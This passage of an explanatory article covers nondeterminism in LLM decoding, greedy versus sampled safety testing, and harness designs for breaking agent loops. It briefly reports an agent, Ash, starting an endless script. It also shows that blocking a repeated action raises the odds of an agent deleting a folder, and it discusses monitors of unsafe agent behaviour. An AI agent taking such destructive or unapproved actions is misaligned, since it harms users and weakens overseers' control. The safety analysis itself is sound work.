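where zᵢ is token i's score, T is the temperature and gᵢ is a random number from a particular distribution, the Gumbel distribution. This gives each token exactly its softmax probability. If the program records the seed, it can generate the same gᵢ later and make the same choices, provided that the scores are also the same.

A run with a fixed seed can still leave a loop, because the random numbers change from token to token. But if the harness restarts a failed run from the same context with the same seed, the run will fail in the same way. Each retry needs a new seed, which the harness should also record.

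Greedy decoding should give the same output for the same prompt every time, but in practice it often doesn't. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (September 2025) describes a test in which the model Qwen3-235B was asked about the physicist Richard Feynman 1,000 times at temperature zero and gave 80 different answers. All were identical for the first 102 tokens, after which 992 continued with "Queens, New York" and eight with "New York City".

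The cause is rounding. With three significant digits, (100 + 0.4) + 0.4 gives 100, because each 0.4 disappears when the computer rounds, but 100 + (0.4 + 0.4) gives 101. A server processes several users' requests in a batch, and the batch size affects the order in which it adds numbers. The scores therefore vary slightly with how busy the server is, and two tokens with nearly equal scores can swap ranks.

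*How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?* (Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty, 2026) measured how often a small model, Qwen2.5-0.5B, changes its top choice of next token when it processes a text in a batch of 32 instead of alone. The choice changed at 62 of 32,640 positions (0.19%), always where the two highest scores were less than 0.05 apart. Processing the text alone again gave the same choices, so the variation is not random, although a user who can't see the batch size can't reproduce it. At this rate, a response of about 365 tokens has an even chance of containing at least one change, and every later token may then differ.

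Changing the number format has a larger effect. In *Greedy Decoding Is Not Precision-Invariant*, Du and Khan (2026) switched six models between two common 16-bit formats on the same hardware, and 49% to 100% of the greedy responses changed, depending on the model and test.

These small variations are unlikely to break an established loop. The largest change that Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty saw in the gap between the two highest scores in this test was 0.086. After 200 copies of a text, the models that Chen and Wang tested typically scored the loop's next token at least 6 points above any other, about 70 times that change. Greedy decoding on a shared server can therefore be hard to reproduce and still have trouble escaping loops.

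Software that always adds numbers in the same order solves the problem but runs more slowly. With it, all 1,000 answers about Feynman were identical. In a separate speed test, the faster of two versions took 42 seconds to handle 1,000 requests, compared with 26 seconds without it. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes a version that also accepts a seed for each request, so sampling is repeatable at any temperature. It slowed the model by 34% on average, and LMSYS recommends it mainly for debugging and reproducibility.

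Without such software, a seed gives only an approximate replay. In *DiFR*, Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues (2025) found that over 98% of tokens matched when a second computer used the same seed. But the second computer received the original text up to each token, so a mismatch could not affect later tokens. If it had instead continued from its own output, with a 98% match per token, about 13% of runs would still be identical after 100 tokens.

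An agent's run also depends on its environment. In *Retriever*, Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2026) describe a robot control system that can replay a run exactly if it has logged the inputs, the timing and the results of all random choices. Such a log shows why the robot acted as it did, but not what would have happened if it had acted differently, because it records the environment's responses only to the actions the robot took.

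### Testing at temperature zero

Many safety tests use greedy decoding because it is simple and takes little compute. *Toward a Principled Framework for Agent Safety Measurement* (Lin, Suri et al., 2026) notes that deployed agents almost never run this way. A greedy test covers one response per prompt, while a sampled system can produce many others. If 5% of the responses to a prompt are harmful, a greedy test may well find no risk, but there is a 40% chance that at least one of ten users who send that prompt will get a harmful response.

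Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, gave five models 313 harmful requests, once with greedy decoding and 10,000 times at temperature 1. The table shows the share of requests that produced at least one harmful response:

| Model | One greedy response | 10,000 samples |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
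| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

The columns differ in the number of attempts as well as the temperature, so they do not show that sampling makes Llama-3.1-8B 46 times as dangerous. A request counts if even one of its 10,000 responses is judged harmful. An automatic judge that wrongly flagged one safe response in 10,000 on average would therefore flag 63% of requests even if every response were safe. The low figure for Olmo-3-7B suggests that the judge was more accurate than that, but some of the cases may still be false alarms.

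In *The Instability of Safety*, Larsen (2025) found that sampling at a higher temperature made models' individual decisions to refuse or comply less predictable without making the models more harmful on average. Larsen gave four models 876 harmful prompts at four temperatures, with five seeds at each. At temperature 0, the models' decisions differed between seeds on 5% to 12% of prompts, partly because of rounding and inconsistent judging. At temperature 1, they differed on 13% to 24%, but the models complied least often, perhaps because their responses were less coherent.

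Averages are also fairly stable from run to run. *PASTABench* (2026), a test of models that monitor agents for unsafe behaviour, ran all 1,139 of its cases eight times at temperature 0.7, and no score had a standard deviation above 1.22 percentage points. A few runs can therefore be enough to estimate an average failure rate, but finding rare failures takes many more.

Lin and colleagues look for these failures by searching through an agent's possible actions instead of sampling them at random. Their program, BOA, builds a tree of the model's possible outputs and the environment's responses, drops very improbable branches, and explores those most likely to become unsafe. BOA still found unsafe sequences on prompts where all four tested models had behaved safely under greedy decoding. The best model scored 0.88 out of 1 on these prompts. Lin and colleagues define the score as the probability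 of safe behaviour but also describe it as the share of explored sequences that were safe. Because the search favours unsafe branches, the score may understate how safely the agent would behave in use.

Greedy tests usually overstate the risk of loops. A reasoning model can loop often in a greedy test but rarely at its recommended temperature. Tests should therefore use the deployed system's sampling settings and repeat each case.

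### Randomness only after an alarm

One compromise is to run the agent deterministically until a detector finds a loop, then sample for a few steps. If an agent takes 10,000 steps and the detector triggers sampling on 1% of them, only 100 steps are random. If each random step has a 1 in 10,000 chance of being harmful, the chance of at least one harmful random step is about 1%, compared with 63% if the agent sampled at every step.

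The calculation assumes that random steps are no more dangerous during a loop than at other times. They may well be more dangerous, because the agent is in a situation it handles badly and the harness may have raised the temperature. Engineers also have less evidence about how the agent behaves during loops, since most of their tests will have covered normal operation. This design makes the agent less predictable in the situations engineers understand least, and it doesn't help with loops that the detector misses.

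### Randomness only among approved actions

A harness can also restrict random choices to actions that are reversible or that a person has approved in advance. This matters most when the harness blocks a repeated action, because the probability of that action then passes to all the others. Suppose an agent is stuck on a failed call:

| Action | Before | Failed call blocked | Only approved actions |
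|---|---|---|---|
| Repeat the failed call | 90% | 0% | 0% |
| Read the error log | 6% | 60% | 67% |
| List the folder | 3% | 30% | 33% |
| Delete the folder | 1% | 10% | 0% |

Blocking the failed call makes the agent ten times as likely to delete the folder. Something similar may have happened in Yu and colleagues' cooking games, where replacing repeated actions led to more irreversible mistakes. Allowing only actions on an approved list removes that risk, but the agent stays stuck if the only way forward is not on the list.

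Someone also has to decide which actions are safe, and for commands this can depend on what the command does. Listing a folder is harmless, but starting an endless script, as Ash did, is not. A list of safe actions that allowed any use of the command line would therefore let unsafe actions through.

A learned model that judges which actions are safe can reduce the risk of a robot's exploration, but does not remove it. *SEVI* (2026) combines such a model, called a safety critic, with a recovery policy for dangerous situations. In three training sessions of three hours each, a robot learning to insert a USB plug had an average of 15 unsafe events, compared with 35 under an earlier method that also used a recovery policy. Its success rate in the final test was 83%, compared with 68% for the earlier method.

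### Stopping and asking a person

The most cautious option is to stop the agent and ask a person. This avoids random actions, but it takes the person's time and attention, and many of the interruptions will be unnecessary. Suppose 5% of runs contain a loop, and a detector catches 90% of them but raises a false alarm in 10% of the other runs. Out of 1,000 runs, it correctly interrupts 45 and wrongly interrupts 95, so about two-thirds of the alarms are false. In *PASTABench*, every model acting as a monitor interrupted too early more often than too late, by at least 29 percentage points.

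People misjudge loops as well. Shapira and colleagues began their experiments after an owner saw two agents replying to each other, panicked and shut down Flux. But a user had been prompting the agents every few messages.

Stopping can itself do harm if the agent is halfway through a task, such as moving records from one database to another. For such tasks, engineers have to define a safe state in which the agent can wait.

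The harness must also enforce the stop. Shapira and colleagues found that their agents could not reliably recognise when to hand a task to their owner. In another experiment, a researcher pressed the agent Ash for one concession after another. Ash said more than a dozen times that it was done responding, but it had no way to block messages, so it answered each new one.
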